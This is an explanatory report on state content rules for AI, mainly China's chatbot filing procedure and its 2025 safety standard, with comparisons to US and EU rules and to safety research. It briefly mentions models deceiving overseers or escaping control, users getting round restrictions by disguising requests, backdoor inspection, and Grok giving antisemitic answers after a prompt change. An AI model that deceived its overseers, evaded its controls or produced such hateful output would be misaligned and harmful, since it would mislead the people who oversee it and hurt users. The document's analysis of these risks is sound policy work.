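# State content regulation of AI systems and its effects on developers' safety practices

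## What state content rules are and how they could affect safety work

State content regulation of AI means government rules on what AI systems may, must or must not output. China and the United States both have such rules, though they differ greatly in force. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require AI-generated content to uphold "socialist core values", a set of 12 values that the Chinese Communist Party made official in 2012, according to The Diplomat's *Aligning AI With China's Authoritarian Value System*. The White House's 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to federal purchasing, so private customers can use any model they like.

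To satisfy rules like these, a developer filters training data, pays annotators, adjusts and tests its models, and monitors how people use them. This work, called content compliance, uses many of the same methods as research into making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, and it may compete with that research for people and computing time. People disagree about whether content rules help such research, hinder it or make no difference, and much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things.

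### Three kinds of rule

A value mandate is a state rule that AI outputs must express, or must not contradict, values that the state has defined. The Chinese duty is a clear example. The American order is a less obvious one because it demands neutrality, but it also specifies ideas that it considers ideological. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism as concepts within it. A government that decides which ideas are ideological has defined values for the model, and a vendor that wants the contract has to work out which outputs would break the rule.

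The US federal mandate is still weak, and its wording keeps changing. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, has issued a contract clause effective 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks vendors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. A duty of accuracy alone would hardly be a value mandate, but the clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

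An illegal-content rule forbids outputs that are already unlawful for anyone to publish, or requires their removal. For example, from 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The text of the ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), uses the definition of the material from a 2011 EU directive. The ban extends an existing prohibition to a new way of making that material.

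Risk-management rules require developers to assess and reduce the dangers a system poses, whatever opinions the model expresses. They include the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover AI in sensitive sectors and in regulated products. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Other rules address frontier risks, the severe dangers from the most capable models: helping with biological or cyber attacks, deceiving the people who oversee the model, and escaping human control.

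One legal text can contain several of these kinds of rules. The AI Act has both an illegal-content rule and a risk-management rule, and Vietnam's AI Law comes close to having all three kinds. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a statute with core principles, prohibited acts and a risk-management framework. Le and Do's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* reports that the principles include alignment with the country's cultural values. Because that clause is a principle, it may not bind outputs directly. The prohibited acts, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026), include creating or spreading forged content likely to cause serious harm to national security or public order.

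A clearer example is a technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its appendix lists 31 risks. The first ones concern content that violates socialist core values, such as incitement to subvert state power, and this part of the list is a value mandate. Later items, including defamation and infringement of intellectual property, concern ordinary illegality. The body of the standard also requires developers to audit their code for vulnerabilities and inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on cue). These are risk-management duties that would make sense under any political system. Because the standard combines these different kinds of rules, a claim that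 it helps or harms safety work should specify the clause.

The borders between the categories can also shift. In *Position*, a paper on how censors can use AI alignment methods, Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn that a state can stretch the legal notion of harmful content under the pretext of national security. For example, an official could apply Vietnam's clause on forged content to a faked video of a terrorist attack, but could also try to apply it to a satirical image of a minister.

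### Where a developer can control output

Ball and Hackemann describe three points at which a developer can shape a language model's output, and rate each by how deep the change goes and how easy it is to make.

The earliest point at which a developer can control content is before pre-training, by filtering the training data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. Crude filters block whole websites or count forbidden words. Subtler ones use a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories and can detect viewpoints as well as keywords. Ball and Hackemann call the resulting change "fundamental". A model cannot describe an event that is missing from its data unless someone supplies the fact later, in further training or in conversation.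 Filtering is also the hardest control to reverse, because a thorough repair means restoring the data and training again from scratch, which is very expensive.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions with approved answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers, and the developer trains a "reward model" to predict which answer they would prefer, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. Some developers replace much of the human judgement with a written list of principles, which makes the model's values easier to change because the developer can edit the list and run the training again. The people who brief the annotators or write the principles choose the model's values.

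These changes alter the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model includes them. But they are shallower than changes to the pre-training data, because the withheld knowledge often remains in the model. Users can often get round the restriction by disguising their requests, and someone with access to the parameters can remove it with further training.

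The last point of control is the software around the running model. A developer can place hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of every conversation and filter what the user types and what the model returns, all without changing the model's parameters. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged the finished text. A developer can add or remove such controls in minutes, though their effects can be imprecise. After Elon Musk objected to some outputs of his company's model Grok, changes to its system prompt apparently shifted its tone quickly, but an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also triggered antisemitic responses.

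The difference in depth matters most when a company publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download. The download includes the effects of post-training and of gaps in the training data, but not the filters, which run on the company's servers. The Chinese standard partly addresses this by requiring providers of models that run on a user's own device to include a keyword library and update it regularly.

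Government rules address all three points. The Chinese standard requires developers to filter all training data before use and to screen user input with keywords, classifiers or other means, and it lists fine-tuning on specially annotated data among the measures a developer may take. The American rules work through disclosure. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum that implements the executive order, allows an agency that wants more than the basic documents to ask a vendor about its training, system prompts and content filters. The agency may also ask about any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations, such as a Chinese value mandate.

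### The double meaning of anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全), which appears in the title of the 2025 standard and throughout its text, means both "safety" and "security". The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China used "security" in their standard's English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for its translation, reasoning that the drafters are mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

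The appendix defines risks that a reader would not expect from either English word. Under the standard, an answer is unsafe if it incites separatism or infringes a copyright. In a medical information service, an answer is also unsafe if it contains no gross error but fails to help the user. None of the 31 items mentions assistance with building weapons, deception of overseers or loss of control, which are what many English-speaking researchers mean by AI safety.

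This makes it easy to misread Chinese "AI safety" in either direction. The Diplomat describes a comparison by the Chinese company Equal Ocean in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored extremely low on safety, apparently because it failed to "provide correct guidance based on socialist core values". Someone who saw only the score would think GPT-3.5 was dangerous. It would also be a mistake to treat everything labelled anquan as censorship. The same standard requires providers to monitor inputs for data theft and adversarial attacks, and to separate the computers that train a model from those that serve it to users, which any Western security engineer would recognise as sensible. A count of Chinese "AI safety" papers, staff or standards is therefore of little use until someone sorts the entries by purpose.

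### What counts as technical safety research

Technical safety research is research on making AI systems reliable, honest, hard to misuse and controllable. Four kinds of it matter here:

- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give real help with, for example, making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network.
- Robustness research studies whether a model's restrictions survive when a user rewords or disguises a forbidden request, and how to make them survive.
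- Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to find out how it arrives at an output, which might one day show when a model is deceiving its users.
- Alignment research develops ways to make a system's behaviour match what people intend, including when nobody is checking.

This research and content compliance can use the same techniques. Ball and Hackemann describe alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic tools", since the fine-tuning that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre. A better test than technique is whether the result would be useful to a developer who faced no value mandate. A list of banned political phrases would not be, but a general method for detecting disguised requests would, even if a compliance team invented it to catch disguised questions about Tiananmen. Some cases remain hard to classify,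 such as a general method that a company never publishes and uses only for politics.

### Three hypotheses

Content rules might advance safety work. A developer that has to keep forbidden political content out of its chatbot needs classifiers, test questions, monitoring staff and people who attack the model to find its weak points. It could then use the same tools and staff to prevent misuse of the model for weapons or fraud. Evidence for this hypothesis would be that, after a content rule took effect, the affected developers' models became harder to misuse in areas the rule does not mention, and improved more than comparable models elsewhere, or that safety researchers adopted methods published by compliance teams. A high refusal rate on political questions would not count as evidence, because the rule itself requires those refusals.

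The rules might instead crowd out technical safety work, so that companies do less of it than they would have without them. Engineers who can fine-tune a large model are scarce, and so is computing time. If a regulator can block a launch over a political answer but never asks about pathogens, the company has a reason to spend its money on political answers. Evidence of crowding out would be a fall, or slower growth, in safety staff, budgets or publications after a rule takes effect, with no such change at similar companies that the rule doesn't cover. Thin safety research at a Chinese company would not be enough evidence on its own, because the company might have done just as little without a content rule if it had less money, weaker models or managers who did not worry about frontier risks.

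Content rules may also have little effect on safety work. A legal or moderation team that never shared a budget with the safety researchers may handle compliance, while the amount of safety research depends on how capable the models are, what competitors do, and what governments demand about frontier risks. In that case, safety research would not change abruptly when a content rule was introduced, and companies with a heavy compliance burden would do no less of it than otherwise similar companies with a light one.

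More than one of these could be true at once. A large company can handle compliance work that would occupy a start-up's whole engineering team. The same rule could benefit robustness research, which is closely related to content compliance, and draw people away from interpretability, which does little to help a chatbot pass a content test. A finding about robustness at Alibaba would therefore be weak evidence about interpretability at a company of fifty people.

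## How China's rules become a test a chatbot must pass

The duty to uphold socialist core values comes from Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The first of the article's five items contains this duty and forbids content that, among other things, incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information. The other four require companies to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, respect other people's rights (such as privacy and reputation), and make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable.

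Article 4 is too vague to build a product from because it sets no limit on how often a model may get an answer wrong and provides no method for checking. Regulators fill the gap with a filing procedure, which a company completes before a public launch, and a technical standard that sets the numerical limits.

Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social ..." to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Regulators generally apply this phrase to any chatbot or image generator that the public can use, not just to news apps or political forums. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a question-answering tool only for its own staff is in principle exempt, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal commentary on filing practice. So is a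 laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

### The two filing systems

Article 17 refers to a registry that China set up in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees next. Under the 2022 rules, a company has ten working days after launching a service to report its name, the type of algorithm, the area of application and a self-assessment. In January 2023, China extended this duty to "deep synthesis", its official term for deepfakes and other generated media. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) points out that the deep synthesis rules bind companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service. Baidu filed its ERNIE model both as a service operator, for its consumer app and website, and as a technology supplier, for its business products.

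*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a much more demanding process for chatbots than the formality that the text of Article 17 suggests. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote it after reading the official documents and interviewing Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the procedure. The lawyers said that a company typically starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is easy. If its product is generative and open to the public, the authorities then require a stricter "large-model filing", in which they test the model themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, did not use that name, and the only public sign of a separate procedure was a separate list of results. One lawyer explained that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

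The process is simpler for products built on somebody else's model. If an app directly calls a model that has already completed the national filing, its operator registers with the local internet regulator instead. The boundary is unclear, according to Mondaq. Writing prompts for the filed model, or connecting it to a company's documents, does not normally change its status. Substantial further training might, but no public rule specifies how much training would. A company that offers an unfiled open-source model to the public under its own name will normally need the full filing. Small companies therefore have a reason to use a filed model as it is, because modifying it could require the full procedure.

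### What the regulator sees

A company attaches several documents to its large-model filing, including:

- a report on its own safety assessment
- the user agreement
- its rules for data annotators
- its list of blocked keywords
- its set of test questions.

It also creates test accounts so that provincial regulators can question the model before release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which.

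The CAC has not published the questions the testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern. If the answers do not satisfy the regulator, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again, several times if necessary. Contact between company and regulator seems to continue after launch, much as it does for ordinary online platforms.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about the details. Some claimed that provincial offices run their own tests, and others claimed that these offices only forward the papers to the central CAC. They also disagreed about whether the company or the regulator starts the process. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the lawyers said even then that the procedure kept changing. It may have become quicker since. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing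 now gives companies one-to-one guidance and that 216 models had completed the filing there by February 2026.

### Registration or licensing?

Experts on Chinese AI policy disagree about whether to call this system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers' observation that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that regulators have turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied with the model.

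Registration gives the state a list of models, while licensing lets it keep a model off the market. A regulator that can delay a chatbot over its answers about Taiwan could in principle also delay one that helps people make weapons, if the government told the regulator to test for that.

For public chatbots, the evidence favours Sheehan, because regulators get access before launch and can hold a product back. Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing better, and also fits the wording of Article 17, which does not mention a licence. Apple's recent experience looks like licensing too. According to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), Apple received approval to offer its AI features on iPhones in July 2026 and registered them for tablets and laptops in November, with a launch to Chinese users planned for December. The company had reportedly trained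 a model specifically for China, with Alibaba's support.

A company cannot formally fail the test. It adjusts the model and tries again, although for a start-up with a few months of funding, endless adjustments would have much the same effect as a refusal. Because the CAC publishes only the successful filings, outsiders cannot calculate the refusal rate. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted a public launch, so the remaining 55% cannot all be counted as rejections.

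Many services do pass. By the end of October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered applications, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. The earlier figures below come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

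| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China added 497 filed services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures do not equal the number of models or companies. The growth suggests that a company willing to do the work can pass the procedure, but it does not show how much a typical applicant had to change its model first.

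### The numbers in the standard

The thresholds come from GB/T 45654-2025, a 2025 standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The 31 risks it lists fall into five groups, which closely follow the five items of Article 4. The main text contains the central obligations, including the limits on bad data and bad answers. Appendix B, provided "for reference", describes how to test for them and how large the test materials should be.

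| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | none |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | none |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | none |

The full keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, and the developer should update it every week. The test bank should have at least 2,000 questions, and the developer should update it at least once a month. It has to cover every language the service supports and every medium it produces (text, images, audio or video). The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870.

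The requirements begin with training data. A developer must sample each source before collecting from it and sample the collected material afterwards. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. The developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the 29 risks in the first four groups. A developer that finds 6% of a website unacceptable therefore loses the other 94% as well. A foreign news site that often criticises the Chinese government could presumably be excluded for that criticism alone.

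Developers must then filter the remaining data, and Appendix B describes how the result is checked. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software inspects at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

The best-known requirement is that at least 90% of the model's answers contain none of the 31 risks, a share the standard calls the qualified rate. The developer has people judge the answers to at least 1,000 random questions from the bank. It also uses software to check the answers to at least 1,000 random questions by looking for keywords or classifying the text. The model must reach 90% in both tests.

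The 90% pass mark applies to the model without the company's filters, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Those filters should catch some of the remaining bad answers before a user sees them, so the mark is less lenient than it may sound for a government that cares so much about political speech. The standard sets no figure for how many bad answers may get past the filters.

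A model could do well on this test by refusing every sensitive question, so the standard also limits refusals. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and it must answer all others. To check this, Appendix B requires two more question banks of at least 500 questions each, one for the model to refuse and one for it to answer. The developer samples at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sample it should refuse and no more than 5% of the sample it should answer.

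The bank of questions that a chatbot must answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A general chatbot therefore has to discuss the country's political system and history in ways that the state accepts. The developer of a specialised model, such as one for medical questions, may leave irrelevant subjects out of this bank, but must then include them among the questions the model refuses.

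None of these tests requires anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise made this point in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* about the May 2024 draft, which used simple questions and answers and did not require red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A model could pass such a test and still give a forbidden answer when a user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. The final standard requires companies to monitor user input for adversarial attacks and suggests that developers train and retest their models on questions known to produce risky output. But the pass marks in Appendix B are still based on questions drawn from a bank the developer wrote.

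### What a pass mark lets through

Suppose 8% of a model's answers are unacceptable and the developer samples 1,000 of them. On average, 80 will be bad, and the model passes if there are no more than 100. The count varies by chance between samples, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6. The limit of 100 is more than two standard deviations above 80, so the model passes about 99 times in 100.

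If the true rate of bad answers were 12%, the model would pass only about 3 times in 100. So a sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish a model somewhat better than the limit from one somewhat worse. (This treats every question as an independent draw. If the bank holds only 2,000 questions and the developer tests half of them without repeats, luck matters even less.)

The larger weakness is that the score is an average over all the risks, and Appendix B sets no minimum score for any single risk. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions, or 1%, need to cover a given risk in the last three groups. A model that fails every question about trade secrets would lose about one percentage point. If 5% of its other answers were also bad, it would still score about 94%.

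Political risks carry more weight because each of the eight has at least 50 questions. Together they supply at least a fifth of a 2,000-question bank, so a model that fails all those questions cannot pass. Failing every question on one political risk, such as separatism, could lower the score by as little as 2.5 points. The refusal test is stricter, but a model can also pass it while failing one risk completely. If separatism supplied only 20 of the test's 500 forbidden questions, the minimum, a model that answered those 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of about 96%, just above the required 95%.

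A Chinese regulator would be very unlikely to accept such a model, even though the written thresholds would not rule it out. Officials with a test account can ask about separatism as often as they like. They also receive the company's question set and can object if the questions are too easy. Their own testing is therefore probably a better guide to what a chatbot must do than the 90% figure.

### What changed from the 2024 version

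The national cybersecurity standards committee issued an earlier version of these rules, technical document TC260-003, in February 2024. CSET's English translation is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The main numbers are the same in both versions: 31 risks, the 5% limit on data sources, the 90% qualified rate, 2,000 test questions, 10,000 keywords, and the 95% and 5% refusal thresholds. The lists of political risks are nearly identical.

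The 2025 standard is looser in several other ways. It drops the rule that a company building on a third party's foundation model must use one that has completed the filing. Some readers had read that rule as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some Chinese lawyers thought enough fine-tuning would make a foreign model acceptable. The new standard also drops a check on the supply of chips and other components, the requirement that at least three responsible managers sign an in-house assessment, and a clause on frontier risks. The 2024 document required companies to act, for example by suspending the service, when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set and announce their own limits.

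The 2025 text also drops two clauses from the 2024 version that concern content more directly. One prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and the other required companies to test user input to guide the model towards "positive" content. These deletions loosen the rules only slightly, because the 5% limit and the filtering duty still exclude most of what the old ban would have covered. A developer may gain some freedom to use harmless pages from a blocked website.

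The new standard also adds requirements for developers to inspect models for backdoors and to make their question banks cover all the languages and media that a service offers. The language requirement makes it harder to test a chatbot only in Chinese and then release it in English too. The standard also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device. It changes the status of the numbers by moving the 90% threshold into the section on model requirements and the sizes of the question banks and keyword library from the main text into the reference appendix.

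### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which does not bind anyone by itself. But the Interim Measures do bind companies, and the standard's introduction states that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The standard describes in detail several of the documents that a company must submit, including the annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. A company could try to persuade a provincial office that it had a better method, but it would risk delaying its launch.

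Provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells content compliance services. Bit Wise reports that NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial interest in making compliance look difficult, but its advice fits the accounts of repeated testing. The model that answered every forbidden question about separatism would usually fail at the 97% threshold.

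Companies also face penalties. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of 2025, found that administrative penalties across China were mainly for content safety failures and failure to file. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled and unregistered products among its main targets. According to Mondaq, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, though that figure also includes other violations. In one local inspection, a company argued that it did not need to register because it only called a model that had already been filed. The regulator disagreed and ordered it to correct the problem.

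Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, helped draft the 2025 standard. They presumably knew they could meet its thresholds, while a smaller competitor may have to hire people or buy services to do so.

Control of training data is probably the weakest part of the system. Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. Officials can question a chatbot through a test account, but they can't easily check its training data.

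### Phones, incidents and human-like services

The filing system reached phones in July 2026. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports a CAC notice listing seven filed services that run on the handset, from Apple, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and Nubia. The CAC added three more in September and October. The standard requires such services to have safety logs as well as a keyword library. The device must be able to upload the logs when online or export them locally.

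Regulators also want providers to report failures after launch. In September 2025, the cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. According to Mondaq, the guide ranks serious violations of socialist core values alongside large data leaks, so a chatbot's political answers can trigger the same emergency procedure. Providers should report such incidents to the authorities immediately if five occur within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they might have a harmful social effect.

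The newest rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services, cover AI that imitates human behaviour when interacting with users. They took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Regulators had already acted against such products under the general content rules. In June 2025, for example, the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the operators of companion apps, including Zhumengdao, because their virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

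A companion app open to the public appears to need the same national filing as any other chatbot, as well as having to follow the new Measures written for its kind of product. The CAC included one human-like service among the 133 that completed the filing in September and October 2026, and its notice cites the 2023 Interim Measures as the legal basis. That basis may change again, because China's National Development and Reform Commission said in July that it would speed up work on a general AI law.

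## What developers do to comply

A company that launches a public chatbot in China does content compliance work at every stage, from collecting training data to handling complaints. The 2025 national standard, which CSET translated, sets out most of the tasks, but companies decide how to divide them among engineers, content specialists and contractors.

### Choosing and filtering the training data

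The start-up's data engineers first list possible websites, datasets and suppliers, and sample each one for forbidden content. They also collect licences for open datasets, logs for pages the company copied from the web, and contracts in which sellers vouch for the source, quality and safety of their data. The standard requires several sources for every language and a reasonable combination of domestic and foreign material, but gives no ratio. Material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign.

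The engineers then filter the data they have collected. A keyword search needs little enough computing power to run on all the data, but it can't distinguish an essay supporting Taiwanese independence from an official statement denouncing it. A classifier can do better but also makes mistakes, so staff read samples of the filtered data as well. According to Bit Wise, Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model that was never trained on forbidden material should not produce it.

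Some forbidden material still gets through, partly because a competitive model needs a lot of English text. In the Financial Times report *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, McMorrow and Hu (2024) quoted an employee of a leading Beijing start-up who called its underlying model "very, very uninhibited". The state supplies some approved text, including a "mainstream values corpus" that Ball and Hackemann attribute to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. But such datasets were still too small to train a leading model on their own, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

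The government also wants Chinese models to learn from websites it blocks, and leaves companies to remove the forbidden parts, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which summarises a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report.

L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies may train on forbidden data and conceal it from regulators.

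In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked for looser rules. It proposed three limits on training data, to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets. Beyond those, it wanted regulators to avoid "excessive control at the input end" and rely more on restricting outputs. Alibaba had a commercial interest in this, but its request makes technical sense because output filters are much easier to change than training data. The final standard loosened the rules only slightly and kept the 5% limit for each source.

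### Two kinds of annotation

After pre-training, annotators write and judge the examples the start-up will use for fine-tuning. Functional annotation teaches the model to do tasks, such as summarising a contract, while safety annotation teaches it to avoid the 31 listed risks. The start-up has to write separate rules for each kind, and annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant law before they begin.

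The standard requires much closer checks on safety annotation than on functional annotation. For functional annotation, reviewers only sample each batch, sending it back if they find inaccurate content and discarding it if they find illegal content. For safety annotation, a reviewer must approve every item, so at least two people work on each one.

A companion draft on annotation, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), recommends that safety examples make up at least 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning. It also divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks, and nobody may hold two of these roles in the same task.

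China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text by October 2025, so the 30% figure may have changed. The figure covers more than annotation for political censorship, because "safety" in these documents also includes matters such as people's physical safety.

Chinese internet users often discuss forbidden subjects in slang and coded language. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that this makes it difficult to outsource the annotation of politically sensitive data to foreigners, who may lack the cultural knowledge to decode such language.

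### Fine-tuning the model

Engineers then train the model on the safety examples. A filter would be easier to build, but the start-up cannot rely on one because the standard's 90% pass mark applies to unfiltered output.

It is fairly simple to teach a model to refuse a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but harder to teach it to answer questions that require an approved response. McMorrow and Hu give the examples "does China have human rights?" and "is President Xi Jinping a great leader?" When they asked about Xi's leadership, Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, listed his accomplishments and called him "undoubtedly a great leader".

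A laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai tested several models with difficult questions about socialist values. Doubao had the highest "safety compliance rate", at 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This suggests that in mid-2024 even the most compliant Chinese chatbot gave many unacceptable answers to difficult questions. It does not mean that Doubao would have failed the official test, because the laboratory chose hard questions.

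### Writing the test questions

Content specialists build the question banks and write down how to judge the answers. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on Chinese AI and information control by Colville, Yang and colleagues, includes some sample questions that appear to come from the national standards committee. One is how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. Another, listed under incitement to subvert state power, is how artists display controversial works that challenge existing values.

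Reports disagree about how many test questions a company needs. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter and gave much higher numbers than the written rules. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes the passage. Companies also had to submit a separate set of questions for the model to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

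| Source | Date | Test questions | Questions the model should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, quoted by Language Log | July 2024 | 20,000 to 70,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| NetEase's advice, reported by Bit Wise | After the May 2024 draft standard | 5,000 to 10,000 | not given |
| National standard, translated by CSET | In force since November 2025 | at least 2,000 | at least 500 |

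Several things could explain the gap between the Journal's numbers and the standard. Some provincial offices may have demanded far more than the written minimum, or the Journal's sources may have worked for large companies whose products covered many languages and media. The figures also date from the first year of the filing procedure and may no longer apply. The Journal's December 2025 report gave a lower figure of 2,000 test questions. The headline of 9to5Mac's summary describes all 2,000 as questions the model must refuse, but the standard puts questions of that kind in a separate bank.

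A question bank also becomes less informative if the company trains its model on it. The standard allows this and does not require the company to reserve some questions that its engineers never see. The company could raise its score by teaching the model the answers, and the model might then do much worse on questions that officials wrote.

### Months of guessing

McMorrow and Hu interviewed an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou that had been through the official review. A team from the CAC audited the company in a conference room at its office. The company failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and its staff asked people at other companies for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, but the whole process took months.

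This is one anonymous account from 2024, although it fits what lawyers told Bit Wise about repeated rounds of testing. The process may be faster now.

Because the regulator does not fully explain what it wants, companies are willing to pay for advice. McMorrow and Hu mentioned groups that helped technology companies through the process in 2024. According to 9to5Mac, Woo's *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, published in the Journal in December 2025, described a "cottage industry" of specialised agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that preparing for the test was much like preparing for the SAT, the American college admissions exam. An agency that has seen many models pass and fail can probably guess the regulator's expectations better than a start-up on its first attempt. These agencies seem to sell preparation more than independent testing. The standard lets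 a company hire an outside tester, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody did.

### Filters and monitors after launch

Once the app is live, software checks what users type and what the model writes. Mind Matters (2023) describes an early system from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. If a user's message contained a sensitive word, the chat disconnected. Otherwise the model wrote a reply, which went through the same filter before the user saw it. In-house or contracted censors also reviewed the outputs by hand. Qihoo 360 said it updated its word list every ten minutes and shared it with the government's internet monitor.

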